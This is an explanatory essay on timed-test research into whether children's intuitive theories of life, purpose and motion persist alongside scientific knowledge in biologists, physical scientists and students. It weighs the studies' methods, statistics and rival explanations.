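# Intuitive and scientific theories in the same expert mind: what timed tests show, and what follows for judges of debates

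## How a timed test can reveal an old belief

Psychologists use timed questions to find out what happens to childhood beliefs about nature after a person learns the science that contradicts them. A typical pair of statements is "The moon revolves around the Earth" and "The Earth revolves around the sun." Both are true, nearly every educated adult knows both, and they have the same grammar and length. In reviewing this work, *Can Science Beat Out Intuition?* (Young, Laca and colleagues, 2018) notes that many adults in a hurry reject the statement about the sun. Those who accept it take longer to do so than to accept the statement about the moon.

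In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked 65 college undergraduates to judge 200 statements about nature as true or false. On the astronomy statements that a young child and an astronomer would judge alike, the students were right 83% of the time and took 3.46 seconds on average. On those that the child and astronomer would judge differently, the students were right 66% of the time and took 3.70 seconds on average.

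The most obvious explanation is an early belief. Children conclude that the sun circles the Earth because they see it cross the sky and don't feel the Earth move. They also conclude, correctly, that the moon does. Most of the timed experiments on such beliefs date from 2009 or later. The most interesting ones tested working scientists, because a biology professor has certainly learned that trees are alive.

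### What children believe first

An intuitive theory is a set of causal expectations about some part of nature that a person forms before schooling and that conflicts with science. According to Shtulman and Young (2019), in *Why Do Logically Incompatible Beliefs Seem Psychologically Compatible?*, children build these theories from innate concepts, their own observations and the beliefs of people around them, and use them much as scientists use theirs, to explain what has happened and predict what will. Some researchers reject the word "theory" because they think children hold only loosely connected fragments of belief. The logic of a timed test doesn't depend much on this dispute, because a single persistent belief could slow an answer just as a whole theory could.

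Three intuitive theories recur in the work on experts. One concerns purpose. A teleological explanation accounts for a thing or event by a purpose it serves. Adults and children both explain pencils by writing and ears by hearing, but children also explain whole organisms and natural objects this way. *Science v. Intuition* (Shtulman, 2014) gives examples from the psychologist Deborah Kelemen's research: birds exist for flying, clouds for raining and lakes for swimming. By early adolescence, children become more selective about what they explain by purpose. Science instead explains rain by a mechanism, in which water condenses in clouds and forms drops that fall.

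Young children also treat self-directed motion as the mark of life, a tendency psychologists have called animism since Jean Piaget described it in the 1920s. They say that the sun and the wind are alive and that flowers and trees are not. They can also lack distinctions that adults make. *Theories of Development* (Carey, Zaitchik and Bascandziev, 2016) describes how Susan Carey's three-year-old daughter thought it funny that statues are not alive and yet you can still see them. Her grandfather was dead, and nobody would ever see him again. The child did not distinguish "dead" from "inanimate", and her mother's patient explanation of the difference had no effect. Most children outgrow this pattern by about age eight according to *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016), or by about ten according to *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes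 Their Science Understanding* (Young and Shtulman, 2020).

The last of the three is about motion, and many people never give it up. On the intuitive view, an object moves only if something has put a force into it, an "impetus", and it keeps moving until that force runs out. In Newton's physics there is no stored force. A moving body keeps its velocity unless a force acts on it, and a bullet slows down because the air drags on it. So the statement "a moving bullet loses force" is false, though it sounds right. "A moving bullet loses height" sounds odd, but it is true because gravity pulls the bullet down throughout its flight.

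People often use the word "vitalism" loosely for the intuition about life that biologists retain, because in the history of science it names the abandoned doctrine that living things run on a special force. Developmental psychologists use the word for a different idea, which they count as progress in a child's thinking. A child with a vitalist view of the body thinks that people take a vital power from food and water, and that this power keeps them active, wards off illness and lets them grow. *Vitalistic causality in young children's naive biology* (2004) reviews the evidence that children reason this way about people, other animals and even plants. Carey and her co-authors put the average age at which this view first appears at six or seven. It replaces an earlier scheme, described by Zaitchik et al. (2014), in which animals are agents that cause and intend things, and whatever resembles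 them is alive. A vitalist child understands that eating and breathing keep a body alive, and can therefore begin to see why plants are living things, as animals are.

The experiments on experts test the earlier scheme, animism, so that is the right name for what a hesitating biologist shows. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009), in *Developmental "Roots" in Mature Biological Knowledge*, asked adults to decide quickly whether things are alive, and compared plants with animals, moving things with still ones, and natural objects with man-made ones. None of these comparisons involves vital energy. Shtulman and Harrington, who took their physiology statements from an earlier study, even classify the vitalist theory as scientific, as the view that children arrive at.

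### Replacement and coexistence

Piaget held that children's ideas change in kind as they grow, rather than only accumulating. In the 1980s and 1990s, Carey and others applied this idea to particular subjects. In *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, Carey (2000) listed number, astronomy, biology, matter, mechanics, chemistry, heat and evolution among them. She concluded that the average student does not complete the changes needed in these subjects until well into the second decade of life.

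This research depends on a distinction psychologists make between two kinds of learning, enrichment and conceptual change. Shtulman illustrates it with the history of astronomy. When astronomers found Neptune in 1846, they added an eighth planet without having to revise the rest of their scheme, which is enrichment. Accepting that the planets go round the sun required conceptual change, because astronomers had to revise their ideas of what a planet was, what a star was and why anything in the sky moved.

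According to Carey, conceptual change rebuilds the concepts themselves. A child who develops a biological idea of life separates "dead" from "inanimate", groups animals and plants together as "living things", and comes to understand life mainly through the workings of the body rather than activity. Some other theorists say that learners move a concept from one branch of their mental classification to another, as when they reclassify air from empty space to matter. Others say that learners revise the deepest assumptions of a whole field. Shtulman and Valcarcel survey these accounts and find restructuring in all of them.

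The idea that learning a scientific theory restructures the intuitive one leads easily to the replacement view, which holds that the intuitive theory is then no longer available. If a child's belief that trees are not alive depended on a notion of "alive" that the adult no longer has, the adult cannot still hold that belief. Shtulman compares this assumption to remodelling a house, which erases the old floor plan. He and Valcarcel describe the replacement view as implicit in the literature, which seems fair. The interviews on which the field relied could hardly have tested it, because adults who have lost the old theory and adults who have merely learned to disregard it give the same answers when nobody hurries them. Carey does not now defend the strict version of the view. She and her colleagues interpret the timed results as a sign that adults must suppress the earlier theory of life, which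 they could not do if it were gone.

Coexistence is the view that an intuitive theory survives in the mind beside the scientific theory learned later, so that the two offer competing interpretations of the same thing. Shtulman and Young distinguish having an idea from believing it. A biologist who takes longer to judge whether plants are alive than whether animals are presumably does not consciously believe that plants are lifeless. On this view, the intuitive theory survives as a representation that can interfere with scientific reasoning even in someone who does not believe it.

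Shtulman and Valcarcel set out a prediction that separates the two views. If the old theory is gone, people who know the science should find "the Earth revolves around the sun" no harder to judge than "the moon revolves around the Earth". If it survives alongside the science, they should be slower on the statement about the sun, wrong more often, or both. Equal speed and accuracy would be hard to reconcile with coexistence, but a delay supports coexistence only to the extent that nothing else makes the statement about the sun harder. Nearly all the care in these experiments goes into ruling out other sources of difficulty.

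### Matching the statements

A congruent statement is one on which intuition and science give the same verdict, and an incongruent statement is one on which they give opposite verdicts. Either sort can be true or false, which makes four combinations. Shtulman and Valcarcel wrote statements of all four for every idea they tested:

| Verdict of intuition and of science | Astronomy | Matter | Life | Motion |
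|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent: both say true | The moon revolves around the Earth | Rocks are composed of matter | Fish are alive | A moving bullet loses speed |
| Incongruent: intuition says false, science true | The Earth revolves around the sun | Air is composed of matter | Coral is alive | A moving bullet loses height |
| Congruent: both say false | The sun revolves around the moon | Numbers are composed of matter | Rocks are alive | A moving bullet loses weight |
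| Incongruent: intuition says true, science false | The sun revolves around the Earth | Fire is composed of matter | The sun is alive | A moving bullet loses force |

The design removes several other possible reasons for a slow or wrong answer. The wording barely changes within each column, so grammar and length can't explain much. Half the statements are true, so a tendency to answer "true" doesn't improve a person's overall score. Because truth is crossed with intuitiveness, the experimenter can check whether people are slow on incongruent statements in general or only slow to say "false". Young and colleagues used the same design, pairing fixed phrases with a long list of things. For example, they paired "need nutrients" with otters, boulders, bacteria and robots, which made some statements true and others false.

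The response lag is the extra time people take to answer incongruent statements compared with matched congruent ones. Both times must come from the same people because raw speed varies for many reasons. In Shtulman and Harrington's study, adults with an average age of 65 took 5.56 seconds per statement and college students took 3.67, but that gap isn't evidence about their beliefs. The gap between their lags on astronomy statements, which does bear on beliefs, was much smaller, with a lag of 0.29 seconds for the older adults and 0.18 for the students.

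Matching equates the sentences but not the things they mention. In the table, coral is a less familiar example of a living thing than a fish is, and that difference might cause a lag. Even when a lag does come from an old belief, researchers still dispute whether the mind suppresses that belief or merely has a weaker link to the scientific answer.

### Deadline tests and self-paced tests

Experimenters hurry people in two ways, and the results do not mean the same thing.

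A deadline test gives people a fixed time to answer, such as 3.2 seconds. Everyone has to answer within the same short window, so response times carry little information. The experimenter counts errors instead, usually comparing them with the errors of people who had no time limit. Some errors will be guesses by people who had not finished reading. Guessing also causes errors on congruent statements, so a deadline test needs control statements as much as any other test does.

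A self-paced test has no time limit. Shtulman and Valcarcel told their students to answer "as quickly as possible without sacrificing accuracy" while a computer timed each key press. Someone who feels the pull of the wrong answer in such a test can wait until it passes and then press the right key, so the data show a delay instead of a mistake. The undergraduates still made plenty of errors, but with people who know their science the response lag is the main measure. Shtulman and Harrington computed it from correct answers only. That makes sense because a wrong answer to "the sun revolves around the Earth" may be quick when nothing opposed the old belief. However, people can also slow down to be careful. If they did so on odd-sounding statements and got them all right, caution might explain the whole lag. The students in the astronomy example were slower and also less accurate, so caution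 cannot fully explain their lag.

An error under a deadline is a wrong verdict given under pressure, whereas a lag is a right verdict given a little later. Writers on the subject tend to use "time pressure" for both, which hides this difference and how much time people had. The average answer in Shtulman and Valcarcel's self-paced test took 3.93 seconds, longer than a 3.2-second deadline would have allowed. In Young and colleagues' version, where one short phrase stayed the same for forty statements in a row, the average was 1.10 seconds.

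### Who counts as an expert

Results from undergraduates alone are poor evidence that intuitive and scientific theories coexist. The undergraduates in Shtulman and Valcarcel's study judged half of the incongruent mechanics statements correctly, which is no better than chance. A student who errs on these statements may have only the intuitive theory. That explanation doesn't work for experts, who have the scientific theory, so the argument relies heavily on them.

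Depending on the study, the experts are physical scientists with PhDs, university professors, or experienced school science teachers. Shtulman and Harrington tested ten science professors on statements from ten fields. The professors came from biology, chemistry, geology, physics, psychology and kinesiology (the study of human movement), and had taken an average of 15.9 college courses in science and mathematics, compared with 4.2 for the humanities professors in the same study.

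Qualifications of this sort guarantee that a person has met the right answer many times, but not that they have practised the judgement being tested. Young and colleagues, who include Shtulman, raise this objection to the best-known expert studies, including his own. A biologist who works on reactions inside cells may have no more practice than anyone else at deciding whether a plant is alive, and a string theorist has no professional reason to think about what purpose moss serves.

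## Biology professors deciding what is alive

Goldberg and Thompson-Schill tested biology professors, who almost certainly knew that plants are alive. The professors worked at Yale and Johns Hopkins and had taught college biology for about 25 years on average, according to Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology*. They did essentially the same task as a group of undergraduates. Words appeared one at a time, in quick succession, and each person decided whether each word named something living or nonliving.

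The living things were animals and plants. The nonliving things were either natural or man-made, and some of each kind moved (rivers and trucks) while others didn't (boulders and brooms). Each comparison corresponds to a mistake that young children make. If the belief that plants are not alive still interferes, adults should be slower or less accurate on plants than on animals. The correct answer for both is "living", so a general bias towards one answer can't explain the difference. Children also say that nonliving natural things and moving artifacts are alive. Adults who are still somewhat influenced by that idea should find it harder to classify a truck as nonliving than a broom. A boulder should also be harder than a broom because, like an animal, it wasn't made by anyone. A river should be harder than a broom for both reasons, since it moves and is natural.

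The undergraduates made more errors and took longer to respond with plants than with animals, with natural things than with artifacts, and with moving things than with still ones.

The delays in such tests are small. Goldberg (2001), in *Does Adult Category Verification Reflect Child-like Concepts?*, had already run three similar experiments, each with about 30 undergraduates. Every student answered 480 times, seeing each word three times. They were more than 50 milliseconds slower to accept plants such as "tulip" and "elm" than animals such as "robin" and "tiger", and almost 10% less accurate. They were about 50 milliseconds slower to reject moving natural things, such as "ocean" and "blizzard", than still artifacts such as "napkin", and over 12% less accurate. A twentieth of a second leaves little time to deliberate. If the delays in the later study were similar, it seems unlikely that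 its students slowed down to overrule their naive classification deliberately, as Scientific American suggests they did. The errors are more striking than the delays, because every student knew the words.

### What changed with expertise, and what did not

Like the students, the professors had more difficulty with plants than with animals, but the difference was significantly smaller for the professors. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill found no difference between the two groups on nonliving things.

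The professors' remaining difficulty counts against a strict replacement view. If learning biology could remove the childhood idea of life, 25 years of teaching it should have been enough. But the difficulty did shrink, which counts against the popular summary that experts in a hurry think like children, or even like undergraduates. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill conclude that mature biological knowledge rests on a developmental foundation that expertise does not "radically" overwrite or erase, which still allows for a good deal of change.

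Press accounts went further than the experiment supports. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2009), for example, said that educated adults must work to override an impulse to class plants with books or office chairs. But someone who takes slightly longer to call a tulip living still calls it living, and participants were never asked whether a tulip resembles a chair.

It's odd that the professors improved on plants but not on rivers and trucks, because the scientific criteria for life settle both kinds of case. Someone who had rebuilt the whole concept around metabolism and reproduction should be better at excluding rivers as well as including ferns. Practice with particular things would be a simpler explanation. Many biologists deal with plants as organisms, but few have a professional reason to consider whether a truck is alive. Young and colleagues' objection that experts may not have practised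 the judgement being tested therefore seems strongest for the nonliving items. Still, failing to find a difference between two groups is weak evidence that they are the same.

Comparing professors with students also can't fully isolate the effect of training, because people who become biologists may have differed from their classmates at the start, and the professors were older. Age probably doesn't explain the smaller plant effect, since the older adults in Shtulman and Harrington's study had, if anything, a larger lag on astronomy statements than the students. Age might explain part of the effect that remained among the professors.

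### Rare words and unfamiliar things

Word frequency is not a good explanation for students' slower responses to plants. People recognise common words faster than rare ones, and plant names are rarer. But in 2001 Goldberg matched the lists he compared on average word frequency, number of letters and number of syllables, and the gaps in response time still appeared.

Familiarity is a more serious problem. A word can be fairly common in print even if people rarely think about the thing it names or can't easily picture it. In four experiments, Shatek and Carlson (2024), in *The influence of movement on perceptions of aliveness*, replicated the 2009 finding that adults have trouble with plants and moving natural things. They also found that the plants and natural things in the 2009 study, largely the items people had found hard to classify, were less familiar and harder to visualise than the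 other items. Familiarity might also explain why the professors had less trouble with plants than the students did, since biologists presumably know plants better.

Familiarity probably explains some of the plant effect, but it explains the effect of movement less well. Rivers and boulders are both natural, so the unfamiliarity of natural things in general can't explain why the moving ones are harder to classify than the still ones.

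Drawings avoid the problem of rare words. Babai, Sekal and Stavy (2006), in *Does the Primary Intuitive Model of Living Things Persist in Adolescence?*, showed 77 grayscale drawings to 49 tenth graders, who had all studied the concept of life in biology lessons the year before. The animals included mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and insects, and the plants were trees and wild flowers. The nonliving objects were either still, such as tools and mountains and other landscape features, or moving, which meant vehicles and celestial bodies.

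| Drawings | Correct answers | Average time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 98.8% | 591 milliseconds |
| Plants | 93.5% | 681 milliseconds |
| Still nonliving things | 96.7% | 671 milliseconds |
| Moving nonliving things | 91.7% | 830 milliseconds |

The tenth graders made few mistakes, but both of the expected gaps appeared. Trees and flowers are surely no less familiar than reptiles, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation of the plant gap here. The gap between moving and still objects is larger but harder to interpret. Both groups included natural and man-made things, which makes that distinction a less likely explanation, but a grey drawing of a star may be hard to recognise.

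### Plants as poor examples of living things

People take longer to confirm an unusual member of a category than a typical one. They are slower to accept an olive as a fruit than an apple, and nobody attributes that delay to a childhood theory of fruit. Plants may likewise be unusual members of the category of living things. *Ignored in sight, out of mind* reports that studies of perception place plants between the clearly animate and the clearly inanimate, in the same region as cars and wind. Plants regularly rank lowest of all organisms for animacy, even below viruses, which the article classifies as nonliving.

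Typicality could therefore produce the plant gap without a lingering childhood belief. It could also explain the trouble with rivers, which resemble living things more than napkins do. Goldberg treats the two explanations as compatible. He suggests that the adult category retains features children associate with life, which would mean that plants are atypical because of what people believed as children. That is plausible, but response times can't confirm it, since adults might find plants atypical for some other reason. Comparing only plants and animals that people rate as equally typical wouldn't help much either. If the childhood belief makes plants atypical, that comparison would remove the effect the experimenter wants to measure.

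Plants may also be slower to classify than animals because animals are especially easy, not because plants are especially hard. The tenth graders classified plants about as fast as motionless nonliving things, and animals at least 80 milliseconds faster than either. This comparison is rough, because accepting something as living and rejecting it as nonliving are different responses. But if people are very quick to spot animals, that could explain the gap without a lingering belief that plants are lifeless. It would not explain the slow answers for nonliving things that move.

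One possible explanation is that movement remains a useful clue to life in adulthood. Shatek and Carlson found that adults intuitively believed that moving natural things can move without outside intervention, and they infer that movement influences judgements of life even without time pressure. An adult who thinks a river moves by itself has a reason to hesitate over "river", and that reason need not be left over from childhood. Everyday life may keep reinforcing the link between movement and life, since the animals and people that adults deal with are alive and move. The similarity between children's and adults' mistakes is good evidence that both use movement as a clue, but weaker evidence that a childhood theory has persisted unchanged.

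Everyday speech might matter too. People often ask whether an animal or a person is still alive, and they talk about live wires and dead batteries, so "alive" doesn't always have its biological meaning. However, Goldberg asked about "living things", Babai and colleagues asked students to sort drawings into living and nonliving, and plants were harder than animals in both studies. The word "alive" alone therefore probably doesn't explain the result, though a wider habit of speech might. Testing speakers of languages that treat plants as animate would be one way to find out.

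People also differ in how large these gaps are. Rissman and Liu (2025), in *Individual differences in animacy cognition are reliable and externally valid*, had 169 English-speaking Americans do the task twice. The size of a person's gap between animals and plants was strongly correlated across the two sessions (r = 0.87), as was the gap between natural things and artifacts (r = 0.84). The scores also predicted attitudes, such as whether people think humans have a right to extract natural resources. If the gaps came only from properties of the words that affect everyone equally, people would not differ so consistently. But the differences could reflect people's knowledge of plants rather than an intuitive theory, since that knowledge could be just as stable and might well go along with views about nature.

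### Brain recordings

*Persistence of the “Moving Things Are Alive” Heuristic into Adulthood* describes an attempt to find out what the brain does during a delay of a few hundredths of a second, using electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages at the scalp. 28 undergraduates at a French-speaking business school saw two drawings side by side and had up to two seconds to choose the living thing. Intuitive pairs showed an animal beside a still object, such as a fox beside a lamp. Counterintuitive pairs showed a plant beside a vehicle, such as a tree beside a helicopter. The students chose correctly on 98% of intuitive pairs and 91% of counterintuitive ones, and their correct answers took 465 and 496 milliseconds respectively.

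The researchers focused on two parts of the EEG signal that earlier work had linked to inhibition, the ability to hold back a strong but unwanted response. The N2 is an early negative wave that many researchers interpret as a sign that the brain has detected a conflict. Researchers associate the late positive potential, which follows, with resolving the conflict and selecting a response. The N2 was more negative for counterintuitive pairs, with reliable differences 142 to 166 milliseconds after the drawings appeared. The researchers also report a larger late positive potential for these pairs, and they take the two results together as a sign that the students inhibited the idea that moving things are alive.

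The late signal does not support this interpretation. In the paper's results, its average over the parietal region, towards the back of the head, was lower for counterintuitive pairs than for intuitive ones (0.35 against 0.46), although the discussion section describes it as greater. The difference was barely significant in this region (p = 0.049) and not significant in the other four.

The N2 result is statistically stronger, but it might have come from the drawings. There were only 12 of them, three of each kind, and each appeared 36 times. Trees and helicopters look different from foxes and lamps, and a difference this early could reflect what the students saw rather than a conflict between two beliefs. Because every counterintuitive pair contained both a plant and a vehicle, the experiment also can't show which caused the difficulty. The participants were business students, so the recordings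 aren't direct evidence about experts.

In her thesis, *Understanding object categorisation through development* (2023), Shatek recorded EEG while adults judged whether things were alive and how they moved. Their brain activity reflected how fast a thing can move, and then more abstract properties, such as how independent its motion is. She concludes that movement is an important clue to what an object is. If that is right, adults may draw on movement whenever they identify something, even when they have no wrong answer to suppress.

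## Physical scientists judging explanations by purpose

Deborah Kelemen and her colleagues asked people to judge whole explanations of why things happen in nature, rather than classify single words as the biology professors had. People made these judgments under a deadline, and the researchers counted their mistakes. They were looking for traces of the childhood habit of explaining natural things by their purpose, such as saying that clouds are for raining and lakes are for swimming.

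Kelemen and Rosset first tested undergraduates, in *The Human Function Compunction* (2009), asking them to judge whether statements were good or bad explanations. Students under time pressure accepted 61% of the purpose explanations that science rejects, compared with 52% for students with no time limit. The hurried students did no worse on control statements, so general carelessness didn't seem to explain the difference.

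Many of these students may have believed the explanations they accepted. Physical scientists are a better test because their job is to explain natural events by causes, and they openly reject explanations by purpose.

### Eighty scientists and a hundred sentences

Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, tested 80 chemists, geoscientists and physicists. According to Bostonia, Boston University's magazine, they worked at research universities such as Harvard, Yale and MIT. Each scientist judged 100 one-sentence explanations as true or false. Half of the scientists had 3.2 seconds per sentence, and the other half had no time limit. College students and members of the public did the same task.

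Thirty of the sentences were test sentences. Each gave a purpose for something in nature, and the correct answer was always "false". Rottman, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influences on the teleological stance*, repeated the experiment in China and printed the full list. It includes "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" and "Germs mutate in order to become drug resistant".

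The other 70 sentences were controls, used to check that people could read and judge a sentence in the time they had. Most gave ordinary causes, either true ("Soda fizzes because carbon dioxide gas is released") or false ("Soup is hot because it is primarily liquid"). Some gave purposes for artifacts and human actions, either true (alarm clocks beep in order to wake people up) or false (houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark).

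The hurried scientists accepted 29% of the test sentences and the unhurried ones accepted 15%. Kelemen and colleagues counted 27 of the 30 sentences, for reasons explained below, so the average scientist accepted about eight when hurried and about four when not. Errors on the control sentences rose by only about three percentage points. Students and community members also accepted more purpose explanations when hurried. Averaged over both conditions, students accepted 51%, community members 47% and scientists 22%.

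Kelemen and colleagues concluded that the tendency to see purpose in nature "gets masked rather than replaced" (quoted in Jarrett, 2012, *The unscientific thinking that forever lingers in the minds of physics professors*). Jarrett overstates the result by adding that time pressure makes the scientists' "child-like, quasi-religious beliefs shine through". Hurried scientists still rejected about seven in ten of the purpose explanations, and the undergraduates in the 2009 study, who had no time limit, accepted nearly twice as many as they did. The experiment also compared two separate groups of about 40 people, so it could not show whether an individual scientist would reject an explanation when given time and then accept it when hurried.

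### Humanities scholars did as well as scientists

In a second study, Kelemen and colleagues gave the task to humanities scholars (73 of them, according to Patheos' *Under pressure, even scientists say things exist for a purpose*, 2012). The scholars also accepted more purpose explanations when hurried, and they did not differ from the scientists in how many they accepted. Kelemen and colleagues infer that a long education of any kind reduces purpose-based thinking, and that specialising in science does not reduce it further.

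This result counts against the argument from expertise, because if historians and literary scholars reject false purpose explanations as often as scientists do, rejecting them may not depend much on knowing the science. A careful reader can notice that "Rain falls in order to allow plants to grow" doesn't explain why rain falls, even without knowing how drops form. Professors may also have been careful readers before university, in which case their education isn't why they reject these explanations either.

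This shouldn't carry too much weight, because the groups were small and about half of the test sentences dealt with living things, which most physical scientists don't study.

### Whether speed affects every group equally

Whether time pressure affected the scientists and the students of 2009 equally depends on the scale. The increases in acceptance look broadly similar in percentage points, at 14 for the scientists and 9 for the students. But the scientists started from 15%, so their acceptance nearly doubled, while the students' rose by about a sixth.

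Odds are often a fairer way to compare groups whose acceptance rates start so far apart. The odds of acceptance are the share of sentences people accept divided by the share they reject. Speed multiplied these odds by about 2.3 for the scientists (from 15/85 to 29/71) and by about 1.4 for the students (from 52/48 to 61/39), so on this scale it affected the scientists considerably more.

The two experiments hurried people in different ways, so I would not conclude from this that scientists are more vulnerable to haste. The students of 2009 read statements from an overhead screen and ticked boxes on paper, so they could still answer after a statement had disappeared. The scientists used a computer that moved on after 3.2 seconds. When two later experiments imposed the same computer deadline on people who were not scientists, the odds of acceptance rose by factors of 2.0 and 2.3, close to the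 scientists' figure. Training probably lowers the number of purpose explanations people accept without doing much to protect the remaining judgements from haste.

### Plainly false statements suffer from haste too

The later experiments come from *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, a critique by Roberts, Handley and Polito. Its main objection is that Kelemen and colleagues compared purpose explanations with all the control sentences together, true and false. If speed exposes a hidden belief in purpose, it should increase errors on purpose explanations more than on other false statements. Someone who leans towards "true" when hurried will make extra errors on purpose explanations, but the same leaning produces correct answers on true controls. Mixing the true controls with the false ones can therefore hide a general tendency to say "true".

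Kelemen's design has a real gap, because all of its test sentences are scientifically incorrect and supposed to be intuitive. Shtulman and Valcarcel varied truth and intuitiveness independently, so they also had statements that were scientifically correct but counterintuitive.

Roberts and colleagues ran two experiments to look at the false controls separately. The first recruited 273 people online, none with more than an undergraduate degree, and the second recruited 250 psychology students in Australia. The false controls included "Pebbles have rounded edges because they are little", which presumably nobody believes, even tacitly. The table shows how often people wrongly accepted each kind of sentence, with the 2009 and 2013 results for comparison. The last column is calculated from the averages.

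| Who judged what | Accepted with no limit | Accepted at speed | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students of 2009, purpose explanations | 52% | 61% | 1.4 |
| Physical scientists, purpose explanations | 15% | 29% | 2.3 |
| Online adults, purpose explanations | 38% | 55% | 2.0 |
| Online adults, plainly false controls | 5% | 14% | 3 |
| Australian students, purpose explanations | 39% | 60% | 2.3 |
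| Australian students, plainly false controls | 5% | 15% | 3 |

Time pressure increased errors on purpose explanations more than on plainly false statements when measured in percentage points, as Kelemen and colleagues had found, but less when measured in odds. Roberts and colleagues also found a larger effect on plainly false statements, using the standardised effect size, which divides a difference by how much people's scores vary. Almost everyone rejects plainly false statements when unhurried, so scores vary little and a small rise in errors counts as a large effect.

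They conclude that haste makes people accept false statements in general, and that purpose explanations are simply among them. That goes a little too far, because no scale is obviously the right one here, and a standardised effect can be large just because a task was very easy. The experiments do show that a bigger rise in percentage points can't by itself establish that purpose explanations are special.

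The same doubt applies to the scientists. A three-point rise in control errors is small, but it would also multiply the odds of an error by about 2.3 if the rate went from 2.5% to 5.5%, or by about 1.7 if it went from 5% to 8%. Researchers could avoid the problem by using control sentences that unhurried scientists get wrong about 15% of the time for reasons unrelated to purpose. If time pressure then doubled the errors on purpose explanations and barely changed errors on the control sentences, the case for a specific intuition would be much stronger.

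Roberts and colleagues also timed the people who had no time limit. If everyone's first response is to accept a purpose explanation, rejecting one should take longer than accepting one. They found no significant difference in either experiment, even among explanations that about half of the people accepted. In the first experiment people took 4.46 seconds to reject purpose explanations and 4.35 to accept them, and in the second they took 4.81 and 4.90.

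This counts against the idea that everyone first accepts the purpose explanation and then sometimes overrules it. However, these participants accepted nearly 40% of the purpose explanations even with unlimited time, so many of them were probably not overruling anything. Scientists who know better might show a delay that these participants did not. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the purpose explanation and the causal one may both come to mind quickly, with about equal conviction. The two would still coexist, but that wouldn't require people to slowly suppress a fast belief.

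### The people left out of the analysis

Kelemen and colleagues left 71 participants out of their analysis. They kept only people who got more than 80% of the control sentences right and, if hurried, answered more than 75% of the test sentences in time. Removing people who couldn't read fast enough makes sense, since their answers would be guesses. But a deadline makes both requirements harder to meet, so the hurried group loses more people, and the two groups may no longer be comparable.

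Using the same requirements, Roberts and colleagues excluded 62 of the 162 hurried people and 11 of the 111 unhurried ones in their first experiment. In their second, they excluded 76 of 125 hurried students and 6 of 125 unhurried ones. An earlier experiment by Roberts, Wastell and Polito, reported in *Teleology and the intentions of supernatural agents*, kept only 34 of roughly 83 hurried participants. Its results, a rise of 18.9 points on purpose explanations and 3.5 on controls, are therefore a less clear replication than they appear.

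The bias probably works against Kelemen's conclusion. Roberts and colleagues gave everyone the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of seven short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the first experiment, the people they kept solved an average of 3.64 puzzles, and the people they dropped solved 2.41. Low scorers also accepted more purpose explanations, so removing them mainly from the hurried group should make the effect of speed look smaller than it is.

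Scientists might differ from students. A physicist who keeps missing the deadline because they think carefully about each sentence would also drop out, and such people may be the least inclined to accept purpose explanations. The results from students can't show which kind of dropout mattered more among the scientists.

### The study in China

Rottman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 105 students in Beijing to find out whether the Western results came from a culture where the idea of a creator is widespread. Chinese schools and universities teach an openly anti-religious view, and the students reported little belief in gods, averaging 1.81 on a scale from 1 to 5.

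The hurried students had 5.3 seconds per sentence, a limit the researchers set from reading times in a pilot. Time pressure raised their acceptance of purpose explanations by 14 points, the same increase as among the American scientists, and raised errors on the control sentences by 6 points. The difference between these increases was only just significant (p = 0.041). The controls again combined true and false sentences, so the objection about plainly false statements applies here too.

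The study helps with the worry about exclusions, because the main analysis kept everyone. Eleven students scored between 60% and 80% on the controls, and leaving them out didn't change the pattern of results. The longer time limit may explain why so few people scored poorly on the controls.

Rottman and colleagues also mention an unpublished attempt, co-authored by Kelemen, that failed to reproduce the speed effect. Other samples in the United States, Ireland and Australia did show it, so the rise in acceptance is probably real, but its cause is disputed.

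They interpret the Chinese result as support for a universal tendency, but leave open whether it is innate, comes from common folklore or grows out of experiences that all children share. Kelemen cautions in Bostonia that the tendency is not innate or hardwired. The experiment can't show which of these origins is right, because all the participants were adults who had grown up hearing people explain things by purpose.

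### Inhibition, knowledge and religious belief

If scientists normally suppress a belief in purpose, those who are better at suppressing responses should accept fewer purpose explanations. The usual measure of this ability is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed colour word. To say "green" when the word "red" is printed in green, they must hold back the urge to read the word. Kelemen and colleagues used this task, tests of science knowledge, and questions about belief in God and in nature as a powerful being. Rottman and colleagues translated most of these measures for use in China.

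In China, Stroop performance was unrelated to acceptance of purpose explanations (r = 0.06). This is slight evidence against the suppression account, although one score from one task is a crude measure of a person's ability to inhibit. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test predicted acceptance better in the experiments by Roberts and colleagues, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.22. But higher scorers were also better at rejecting plainly false controls, and those correlations were about as strong (0.41 and 0.27). The test may therefore measure careful reading rather than the ability to hold back a belief in purpose.

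Chinese students who knew more biology accepted fewer purpose explanations (r = −0.35), as did those who knew more geoscience (r = −0.30), even after the researchers allowed for errors on the controls. Yet American scientists did no better than humanities scholars. Perhaps knowledge helps only up to a point, which both groups of professors had passed. Or perhaps the students who knew more science also read more critically.

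In the American studies, participants who believed in God or in a powerful Nature were more likely to accept purpose explanations. Jarrett suggests that the scientists' hidden intuitions fed into their beliefs, but the influence could just as well run the other way. A chemist who thinks of the Earth as one large organism has a considered reason to accept that it has an ozone layer for protection. The chemist's acceptance expresses a current belief, so we need not suppose a childhood theory that science has covered up.

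Among the Chinese students, belief in gods was unrelated to acceptance (r = 0.08), but so few of them were believers that the study could hardly have found a relationship. Rottman and colleagues also had to discard the questions about nature because translators found the Chinese wording ambiguous.

### What "in order to" means to a scientist

Scientists with unlimited time still accepted 15% of the purpose explanations, about half the share that hurried scientists accepted, and time pressure can't explain those answers. Some of these answers may be slips and others sincere beliefs, but some scientists may have taken the sentences to mean something true.

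The three sentences that Kelemen and colleagues dropped offer some support for this. They were about earthquakes, geysers and volcanoes, and were dropped because unhurried scientists endorsed them. One was "Volcanoes erupt in order to release underground pressure". A geoscientist would understandably agree, since pressure causes an eruption and the eruption releases it. "In order to" is a natural if loose way to describe that process, and people can use it without thinking that a volcano has a goal.

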